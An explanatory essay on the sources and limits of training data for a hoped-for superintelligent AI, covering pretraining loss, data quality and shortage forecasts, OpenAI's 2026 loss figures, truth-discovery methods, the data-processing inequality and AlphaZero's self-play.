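# Where training data for a superintelligence could come from, and whether an AI could produce its own knowledge

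## What AI models learn from, and what is wrong with it

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, which learned mostly from text that people wrote, including web pages, books, scientific papers, forum arguments and computer code. Some of the companies that make these models want to build superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms the best human experts in practically every intellectual field.

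The written record contains much of what people know, along with many things they misremember, exaggerate or make up. It contains nothing that nobody has discovered yet. The supply of text is finite, and machines now write a growing share of it. A model that learned only from this text might at best match the best-read person alive. A superintelligence would have to know more than the people who wrote the text and be right more often, which raises the question of where the extra knowledge would come from.

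### How a model learns

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and train the model only to predict the next token from the text so far.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and spreads its probability over all the tokens that might follow. Suppose it gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.5. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. Had the model given "chocolate" only 0.05, the penalty would be about 3.0, and a probability of 1 would cost nothing. Averaging over all N tokens of a text gives

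loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this average falls. When researchers compute it on text the model has never seen, they call the result the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Lower is better.

Prediction in this sense is the same thing as compression, because a program that can guess most of a text needs to store only the parts it gets wrong. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. But the loss measures how well a model predicts text, regardless of whether the text is true. If most pages that mention a myth repeat it as fact, a model lowers its loss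 by predicting the myth.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model tries things, and training adjusts it towards what scores well. For example, a model asked for a program that sorts a list of names writes a hundred versions. A computer runs each one on some test lists, and training makes the versions that sorted correctly more likely next time. No person had to write the program. The test run is an outside check, meaning a test of correctness that does not depend on the model's own judgment. A proof checker or a laboratory measurement can do the same job. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest.

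According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Much of the dispute that follows is about whether later training can also create knowledge.

Synthetic data is training data that a machine wrote or computed, rather than data recorded from people or the world. For example, a model writes twenty solutions to an algebra problem with a known answer, a script discards those with the wrong final answer, and the rest are used to train the next model. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a company that builds coding models, describes nearly the same process, although Magic used the solutions to test its models, not to train them. Training a model or its successor on the model's own outputs is called self-training.

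### Where the data comes from

Developers draw on seven main kinds of source. The leading companies do not publish the proportions in which they mix them.

| Source | What it supplies | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web | Most of the bulk: nearly every topic and style, in many languages | Errors, spam, repetition, a growing machine-written share |
| Books | Long, edited explanation and argument | Copyright; a small total beside the web |
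| Licensed archives of news, journals and forums | Specialist or edited text that sits behind paywalls | Price, and owners who refuse |
| Paid experts | Worked solutions, corrections and rankings of model answers | Slow and expensive work |
| Practice environments | Scored attempts at tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass | Someone has to build the task and a sound way to score it |
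| User interactions | What people ask for, and which answers they accept or correct | Privacy; users often cannot tell whether an answer is right |
| Model-written text | Any amount, on any chosen topic | The writing model's own mistakes |

The choice of web pages makes a large difference. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public model recipe and one public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025 the public collections drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers had trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. Better text cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7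 for better model designs.

These were very small models, and Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for larger ones. A small model has so little capacity that every poor page displaces a better one, but a very large model may do best when trained on nearly everything available, including the poor pages. Patel and Han's numbers also understate the contribution of work on model design, since much of that work made larger training runs possible.

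### Quantity, quality and coverage

People who worry that AI will "run out of data" may have any of three shortages in mind, and the remedies differ.

Quantity is the number of tokens. Models need so many because their sample efficiency is low, meaning they learn little from each example. Humans still need far fewer examples for many skills. Quality is how much of the text is correct, clear and worth learning from. Coverage is how much of the relevant range of facts and skills the data contains. An error-free medical encyclopedia can still leave out a rare disease, and another trillion tokens of celebrity news would increase quantity without covering a skill like welding.

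Easing one shortage can worsen another. Discarding every doubtful page raises the average quality of the text, but it leaves the developer with less text and removes obscure subjects that only those pages discussed. Patel and Han point out that aggressive filtering also forces the developer to train the model on the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a larger, less filtered collection.

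Outsiders can't easily tell which subjects a model's training data covers, but developers can measure part of this. Magic computed loss separately on held-out material from 167 domains to find gaps in its own data. From fitted curves, it estimated that its recipe would match DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading model that anyone can download, on unseen computer science papers with about 1/120 as much training computation, but on mathematics papers it would need about 1/21 as much. Some of the gaps are deliberate, because the company wants a model for coding and AI research and so gave low priority to local news, sport and facts about notable people.

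Other gaps in the data are unintentional. Laboratories seldom publish failed experiments, little of a surgeon's feel for tissue gets into print, and no text contains the answers to open scientific questions. Measuring a model's loss on existing documents cannot reveal these gaps, because no document contains the missing knowledge to test against. The gaps hardly matter for an ordinary chatbot, but they may be the most serious of the three shortages for an AI that is supposed to surpass the best experts.

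### How good the existing record is

Wikipedia is a staple of training data, and researchers have checked it more closely than most of the web. The best-known comparison dates from 2005, when the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. Across 42 usable reviews, the experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article versus three. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors. *Britannica* criticized the study's method, and *Nature* defended it.

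Later studies were narrower. Kräenbring and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia*, compared German-language articles on 100 drugs with standard pharmacology textbooks. The articles agreed with the textbooks on 99.7% of what they stated but contained only 83.8% of the textbooks' information, so by that standard they were largely accurate but incomplete. Semnani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in the encyclopedia. At least one of any two contradictory statements must be wrong, but the method misses errors that no other article contradicts.

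The three studies measured different things, so they do not show a trend. They do suggest that the most carefully edited part of the free web is mostly right but still contains many errors. This is close to a best case, because most web pages cite no sources and don't have many people editing them.

AI is also writing a growing share of the text on the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tested English-language pages from the public web archive Common Crawl with a program that detects machine-written text. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. The sample includes pages written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which lowers the figure. Among pages dated after the release, the share was over a third.

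Machine-written text is also more common on some kinds of site than others. In the samples from early 2026, about 9% of pages on .com addresses showed signs of machine writing, against 4.6% on .org and around 1% on .edu and .gov. Developers can therefore still find human text by choosing which sites to collect from, though they will have less text to use.

The methodology page of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives reasons both to trust these percentages and to treat them with care. Pew drew 10,000 pages from each of 49 crawls, 490,000 in total. On about 62,000 of them, the free detector agreed with a commercial one 96% of the time. The free detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it probably flags about that share of pages by mistake. The figure for recent pages is less certain because only 10% to 15% of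 pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages are not a random sample of the web. However, an independent study by Dolezal and colleagues, using a different archive, also found 35% for new websites. Common Crawl probably has too few pages from sites with paywalls or logins.

The detector measures style and can't test facts, so a page it flags as written or heavily edited by a machine may still be accurate. The worry is that when successive generations of models learn from model output, they can lose rare content and become increasingly distorted, which researchers call model collapse.

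### The forecast of a shortage

The standard reference on the quantity of training data is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a forecast from the research group Epoch AI. It estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It also forecast, with 80% confidence, that language models would use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, a period that has now begun.

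Estimates of the stock depend on which text is judged worth using and how often it can be reused. Two years earlier, the same group had counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected them to run out by 2024. Two findings then raised the estimate, although very little new text had appeared. Carefully filtered web text turned out to train models as well as books and papers do, or better, which multiplied the stock of good text by about five. Developers can also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied the effective stock again by two to five.

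The date also depends on commercial choices. A company can train a smaller model on more text than is efficient, because a small model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining. They projected that models would use up the stock by 2027 if overtrained by a factor of 5, and by 2025 if overtrained by a factor of 100. Patel and Han estimate that today's frontier models are overtrained by a factor of up to 100. If both that figure and the estimate of the stock are right, the most heavily overtrained models had already used up the public human text before the main window began.

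Villalobos and colleagues did not predict that progress would stop at that point. They thought developers could keep the text fixed and enlarge the model, with gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in efficient computation before they flatten. They expected progress beyond 2030 to need something new, and named synthetic data, learning from other material such as video, and better use of each token as the most likely candidates. They left private messages out of the count for legal reasons and because the messages are split among rival companies. They left out synthetic data because, as of 2024, it had reliably helped only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

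### What happened in 2026

Outsiders long had little to test such forecasts against because the leading companies did not publish their pretraining results. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki said the purpose was to give companies a common measure for setting safety limits, but the figures are also direct evidence about the supply of data, because the loss should have levelled off if a shortage of text were holding back pretraining.

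*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the later stages of training supplied almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the published points. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times faster. The factor depends on how one draws the lines, and a Swedish news report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), gives METR's range as four to ten.

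The formula above converts these losses into probabilities. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports from Pachocki's post that GPT-4 scored around 0.91 and that OpenAI has since gone below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 40%; at 0.8 it is about 45%. This probability grew by about 2% of its value each year at the old pace, and grows by about 17% at the new one. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with the emergence of "transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics".

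Anthropic responded in December with its own loss curve, which Kaplan published. It also falls over time. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also falls faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because the loss had kept declining during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two curves can't be compared directly because the companies measured loss on different texts.

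So pretraining continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic after Epoch AI's window opened. The loss record is not enough evidence to conclude that the data shortage was a false alarm.

One reason is that OpenAI has not disclosed why its loss fell. The company may have found more human text, produced good synthetic text, learned more from each token, or simply used more computing power, and each would have different implications for where new knowledge comes from. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. This is a guess based on public hints, but it fits the dates. If it is right, progress would not continue at the same rate, because the catch-up was a one-off. Magic's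 experience provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. The company attributes a more than tenfold gain in efficiency to tens of separate changes in model architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation, and only data curation concerns the data.

The test is narrow. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed sample of its own internal code, and according to Don't Worry About the Vase, the company concedes that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also split text into tokens differently from GPT-4o, which changes any average per token, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If it doesn't, the early part of the curve would be distorted more than the bend in 2026.

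For now, the restriction to code seems a smaller problem than the undisclosed causes. Recent models train more heavily on code, so they might improve there without improving elsewhere, but Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found some evidence against this. Across 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026, loss on code, on web text and on a miscellaneous collection moved closely together, though less closely between individual datasets. It is unknown whether the same holds inside OpenAI.

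Much of what makes a model capable also doesn't show up in its loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Ivanov found that among models with equal loss, newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models were improving overall. Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suspect that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem, which next-token loss does not measure.

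A more basic limit is that the loss on OpenAI's code measures how well a model predicts what OpenAI's programmers wrote. Knowing a better way to write the same function would not lower the model's loss, and might raise it. Falling loss is good evidence that models are absorbing more of the structure in human text, but it is not direct evidence that they know anything the text lacks.

### Three views

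Writers disagree about where a superintelligence would get the rest. Some hold that the flawed human record is enough, because a sufficiently good learner can infer the truth despite errors in the record and combine facts that no one person has known together. Others hold that computation alone can yield new knowledge, so a machine with enough time to reason, calculate and practise could go beyond the record without new observations. Still others hold that a model relying only on its own judgement will stop improving or accumulate errors, and that lasting improvement needs outside correction from working code, experiments or people.

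## The view that the flawed human record is enough

A model that learns from flawed text need not repeat its errors. A historian who reads forty conflicting accounts of a battle can write a better account than any of them, because the witnesses made different mistakes, some of their stories don't fit the terrain, and the historian knows that a few of them have lied before. People who think human text could be enough to train a superintelligence expect a model to do something similar, by working out what the world must be like for people to have written what they wrote.

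### Independent errors cancel

The oldest part of the argument is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each source independently has a 60% chance of giving the right one. With three sources, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 sources, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though each source is still right only 60% of the time.

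Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right answer can be the most common one even when most sources are wrong. People who misremember the year of a treaty, for example, give many different years. If 30% of sources give the right year and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, each wrong year gets only 7%.

Pretraining has an effect similar to counting votes. Suppose 60% of the texts that answer a question give answer A and the rest give B. If a model assigns A a probability of 0.6, its average penalty is 0.67. If it assigned A 0.9, the average would rise to 0.98, because the penalty on the texts that give B would be so much larger. The model therefore does best by matching the proportions in the text. But a user who takes the model's most probable answer gets the majority's choice, which can be right far more often than the typical source.

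### True statements fit together

Voting treats every question separately, but facts are connected. Knowing that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north helps predict its six hours of daylight in December, its long summer evenings and many of the complaints its residents post online. A page that put Oslo at Madrid's latitude would not help predict anything else. A model that can't store every sentence therefore predicts better if it stores the correct latitude.

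The saving is easier to measure in arithmetic. There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers. A table of all the answers is long, while a rule for addition takes a few lines. Suppose the text also contains some wrong sums, each wrong in its own way. To reproduce one of them, a program has to record which sum is wrong, which takes about 20 bits, and the wrong answer, which takes about 11 more. Once the program has the rule, it needs no extra space for the correct sums. A learner short of space can therefore store truth more compactly than scattered error.

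The argument from compression, which Pachocki applies to pretraining as a whole, generalizes this. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows how to turn a model's predictions into a file size. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/16 takes four. The total over a text is the size of the compressed file.

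Greene tried this with Qwen3 models on a megabyte of news articles from 2026. The articles were published about a year after the models were released, so the models could hardly have memorized them. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The standard program gzip reduced that to 3.03, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and a larger one to 0.60. Spelling and grammar account for part of that reduction. Defenders of the argument say that once a model has exhausted those, it can compress text further only by capturing what the text is about. For example, being able to solve a physics problem helps a model predict the last line of the worked solution.

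A large enough model might compress text well because it has memorized it, so Greene points out that an honest count must include the model. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes, and Greene estimates that it would have to compress about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text before it beat an ordinary compression program. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) passed this stricter test by shrinking a billion bytes of Wikipedia to a total of 105.39 megabytes, including the decoder and the pretrained starting weights. The model keeps learning as it works through the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning, so the compressed file doesn't need to include the final model, which leaves very little room for hidden memorization.

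A

program that decompresses Wikipedia's text must reproduce it exactly, including every mistake its editors left in. Compression separates regular patterns from exceptions but keeps both. Defenders reply that the separation matters because if a model holds a rule for addition and a list of wrong sums, later training can teach it to answer from the rule.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour the truth in this way. The study trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched these proportions would put half its probability on the correct solution. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) put 59% on the correct solution. Later models, with up to 3 billion parameters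 and a larger training set, put about 55% to 57% on it.

The preference is real but modest, and compression may not be the cause. The three smallest models had the least storage capacity but showed no preference for the truth, though the measure is biased against small models. Krestnikov also expected models to resist a false rule more strongly if it took more space to store, but found no such pattern. Krestnikov now treats compression as a motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they demonstrated.

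The link between compression and understanding is also loose at the largest scale. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster in 2026, but Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, observing that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Learning who is reliable

A cardiologist, a supplement seller and a teenager will finish the sentence "The best thing for your heart is" differently. A model can predict the ending better if it infers who is writing, so training favors learning which writers tend to be right.

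Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and that models learn to group them into a "truthful persona". They tested the idea with invented speakers who wrote arithmetic equations in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. When some speakers were reliable on every operator and others on none, the model extended the pattern to an operator it had never seen certain speakers use, predicting right answers from the reliable speakers and wrong ones from the unreliable speakers. The model found no such pattern when each speaker was right about different operators. So a model can learn which sources to trust if sources that are reliable on one subject tend to be reliable on others.

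This can also change what a model absorbs afterwards. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements marked with one of two meaningless strings of letters. Statements with one string always agreed with the rest of the training data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, each marked with one of the two strings and nothing else to show whether it was true. The model absorbed more of the statements marked with the reliable string. The effect was small, though it grew with model size. In one test the model learned even more from statements marked with a string that had not appeared in its earlier training, which the researchers could not explain.

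Ordinary training text lacks such markings. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy in models, notes that developers usually mix documents together without recording where each came from, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A polished hoax could therefore pass as a reliable source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers when a user reported what a named source had said. The changes had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources.

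Defenders can answer that this experiment tested how models treat a claim in conversation, which may differ from how they learn in pretraining. The lack of labels also looks fixable. Researchers have trained small models on documents tagged with their web addresses, and *The SMeL Test* describes this approach as promising.

### Truth discovery

Researchers had already written this kind of reasoning down as explicit formulas. In the field of truth discovery, they take sources that contradict one another and estimate both which claims are true and which sources are reliable. The problem is circular, since a source is reliable if its claims are true, and a claim is probably true if reliable sources make it. A Google team handled this in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) by starting from a guess and repeating the calculation until the estimates settled.

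The basic version assumes that a source with reliability A gives the true answer with probability A, and each of n possible wrong answers with probability (1 − A)/n. Every answer starts with a score of 1, and each source multiplies the score of the answer it gives by nA/(1 − A). Dividing an answer's score by the sum of all the scores gives its probability. A source's new reliability is the average probability of its claims.

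Dong and colleagues use the example of Barack Obama's nationality, which four web pages give as American and two as Kenyan. If every page starts with a reliability of 0.8 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies its answer's score by 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40. "American" then scores 40⁴ and "Kenyan" 40², which makes "American" 1,600 times as probable.

A second, invented question shows how the loop works. Page P, one of the "American" pages, dates a bridge to 1911, while page Q, one of the "Kenyan" pages, dates it to 1912. No other page mentions the bridge.

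| | At the start | After one step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability of P | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Reliability of Q | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Probability of 1911 | 45% | 69% |
| Probability of 1912 | 45% | 8% |

At first the two dates for the bridge are tied. P's new reliability is the average of 0.999 (for Obama's nationality) and 0.449 (for the bridge's date), and Q's is the average of 0.001 and 0.449. With these values the calculation favours 1911 by about nine to one, because P's claim about Obama's nationality is much more likely to be true than Q's.

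The team also ran a fuller version that allows for mistakes in extracting facts from pages. They used it on 2.8 billion facts to score 119 million web pages. They checked 100 high-scoring websites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of the 85 had a high PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance based on the links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. This is good evidence that comparing claims can reveal something about accuracy that measuring popularity does not.

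But the method's error fell by about half when the researchers started from Freebase, a public database of facts, instead of the blanket value of 0.8. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because Freebase also supplied many of the answers they used for scoring. Defenders of the view can accept the result fairly easily, because reference works are part of the human record.

### Copied errors

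The jury theorem needs independent sources, but websites often copy one another. If all 101 sites repeat one page, they count as one source, and the majority's chance of being right drops from 98% back to 60%. Partial copying also lowers that chance. If 51 of the 101 repeat the same page, they outvote everyone else and the chance is still 60%. If only 21 do and the rest are independent, it is about 71%.

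Dong and colleagues assumed that sources were independent and acknowledged that this was a problem. Methods for detecting copies existed in 2015, but nobody had made them work across billions of web sources. Machine-written text may make the problem worse, because thousands of pages written by the same few models can repeat those models' mistakes in different words.

Defenders reply that copying leaves traces. Developers can delete near-identical pages before training, and pages that share an odd typo or an unusual phrase probably share an origin. These methods work well for literal copies but badly for claims that people or machines have reworded many times, which is how many popular myths spread.

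### Shared misconceptions

People can also make the same mistake without copying each other, when the same thing misleads them all. If each source has only a 40% chance of being right, the jury theorem implies that adding sources makes the majority less likely to be right. The majority is right 35.2% of the time with three sources and only about 2% of the time with 101.

The second mechanism can also fail when a false belief is consistent. Krestnikov ran the mathematics experiment again with errors that all followed one consistent false rule, and the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. Models preferred the false rule in 72% of comparisons when it supplied 60% of the examples, and in 90% when it supplied 80%. Models also failed to favour original Wikipedia paragraphs over copies that consistently replaced France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. One false rule of a different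 design fared worse against the truth, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

The defenders' best reply is that there was little to contradict these false worlds. Real misconceptions conflict with other facts. Someone who believes the Earth is flat, for example, has trouble explaining flight times in the southern hemisphere. A model trained on airline schedules as well as flat-Earth forums has evidence against the forums' claim, however many posts repeat it.

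The strength of this reply depends on whether the record contains the conflicting facts and whether anyone could recognize them. Until the 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, so neither a vote nor a preference for reputable sources would have corrected the error. A very good reader of the published record might still have suspected an infection, because pathologists had described spiral bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century and a Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics since the late 1950s. But it would have been hard to tell this hypothesis from the many wrong ones that also had a few odd reports in their favour. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren changed medical opinion by growing the bacteria and testing the idea on patients, and Marshall drank a culture of them.

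### Knowing what is true and predicting what people write

Since pretraining rewards a model for predicting popular myths, a model could have learned the correct fact and still repeat the myth. For example, in a forum thread about swallowed chewing gum, the most likely next post may well be that gum stays in the stomach for seven years.

Joshi and colleagues found signs of such a gap using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with popular falsehoods. Alpaca, an early chat model, gave truthful answers to 39% of the test questions, according to an automatic grader. After a short round of extra training on truthful answers to other questions, it scored 74%. Human graders saw a smaller gain, from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers instead lowered the automatic score to 10%. The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so the extra training probably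 changed which answers the model gave without adding new facts about the test topics. In the small arithmetic model, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from its internal activity before it replied.

To defenders, this suggests the problem is easy to solve, because a little later training was enough. There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. "No" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. And when the researchers used Alpaca's internal activity to predict whether its answer would be truthful, they were right only about 70% of the time.

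A larger difficulty, for superintelligence in particular, is that this kind of training offers no examples of being right where experts are wrong. Joshi and colleagues count a statement as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in the field accept. Training to that standard can move a model from what the public says to what experts say, but a model that has learned to imitate the most careful writers may imitate their mistakes as well. Defenders have to hope that the model learns truthfulness as something more general than sounding like an expert, and these experiments can't distinguish the two.

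### Facts nobody recorded

Cross-checking cannot fill gaps in the record, such as the unmeasured effect of a new compound on the liver. Joshi and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own hypothesis, which implies that a model could not extend its truthfulness to contexts where the training text contains no true statements.

Defenders answer that much of what nobody has written down can be worked out from what people have written. Perhaps no book gives the distance between two particular villages, but anyone with their coordinates can calculate it. No person has read all of medicine, chemistry and materials science, so a reader who had might reach valuable conclusions that nobody has reached yet. A model that has read about thousands of similar compounds could also guess a compound's effect on the liver better than a chemist can.

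Where the known facts fit several answers equally well, a better reader would see this more clearly but would still have to guess. Some defenders therefore make the weaker claim that the record is enough to produce a mind that can find out the rest for itself. This is easier to believe, but it makes human text only a starting point and leaves open how such a mind would learn more.

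## The view that computation can produce knowledge without new observations

Mathematicians discover new things by reasoning, and supporters of this view expect an AI that has read the whole written record to do the same on a far larger scale, without reading more or running experiments. The main objection is a theorem that seems to rule this out.

### The data-processing inequality

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in another room. A witness sees it through frosted glass and reports the right side 90% of the time. Before the report, a listener lacks one bit of information about the coin, and the report supplies 0.53 bits on average. Those 0.53 bits are the mutual information I(X;Y) between the coin X and the report Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a second person repeats the report correctly 90% of the time, the retelling Z matches the coin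 only 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits about it.

The data-processing inequality generalizes the example. Whenever someone computes Z from Y alone,

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Even a hundred-page analysis of the witness's words cannot carry more information about the coin than the words did. The proof counts what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

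The term I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already has Y. It is zero because Z came from Y alone. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) must be at least as large as I(X;Z). They are equal only when Z preserves everything in Y that bears on X. Xie states the result in *Lecture 4*, a set of university notes on information theory: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

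Let X be a compound's effect on the liver, Y the human text that a model trained on, and Z the text the model then writes. A successor trained only on Z cannot have more information about X than Y contained. Sampling thousands of different answers does not change this. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that randomness inside the system adds information about X only if it is coupled to something that correlates with X, and a random number generator's output is unrelated to X.

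A related result applies when there is no outside variable. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Running a program on a text cannot produce an output more complex than the text and the program together, apart from a small constant. By this measure, a million games of chess that a simple program played against itself contain hardly more information than the program and the rules.

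### Facts that take work to reach

In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. Finding these factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, although anyone can check the multiplication in a few minutes. Yet the factors contain no information in the theorem's sense, because they could not have been different and so there was never any uncertainty to reduce. If X is the pair of factors, both sides of the inequality are zero.

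Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the factors as soon as it had the number. Cole had the number without knowing its factors, and today's computers are in the same position with much larger numbers.

So the inequality still allows a machine to work out what follows from things it already has, but not to find out by thought alone how a coin landed. How much a machine could learn without new observations therefore depends largely on how many important questions can be answered by calculation, like Cole's factors, and how many require observation, like the coin.

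*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* explains the success of synthetic data differently. According to the paper, the inequality applies to any process that receives no new information about X, and a model's self-made data can help only when the process also receives something else that correlates with X, such as feedback from a verifier or an environment. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in mathematics, because a proof checker counts as an outside signal under this one but is also a program that an AI could run without access to the outside world.

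### AlphaZero

The standard example of learning by computation alone is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game and no human games to study. It started by playing at random and learned from games against itself, 44 million of them in chess.

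AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Suppose it gives a knight move a probability of 10% and estimates the result at 0.2. Before choosing a move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, and 400 of them begin with the knight move because the positions it leads to look promising. The same side eventually wins the game. Training then pushes the knight move's probability from 10% towards 50%, its share of the simulations, and the estimate from 0.2 towards 1, the actual result.

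In this way the network learns to guess immediately what previously took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and finds even better moves. The rules provide a reliable check on this process, because AlphaZero uses them to generate legal positions, recognize when a game has ended and score it. Silver and colleagues also supplied a few small hints, such as the grid layout of the board and the typical number of legal moves, which they used to set how much the program experimented.

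Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported the full results in *AlphaZero*. After training for chess for about nine hours on thousands of specialized chips, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program that relied on rules and heuristics written by strong players. AlphaZero won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one with a strong library of opening moves. After 13 days of training for Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program and the strongest Go player known.

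AlphaZero rediscovered the 12 most popular human chess openings, but it also gave up pieces early for advantages that appeared much later, which surprised experts. The former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote of such machines that "we can actually learn from the new knowledge they produce". AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, against roughly 60 million for Stockfish, so its strength came from judging positions well, not from examining more of them.

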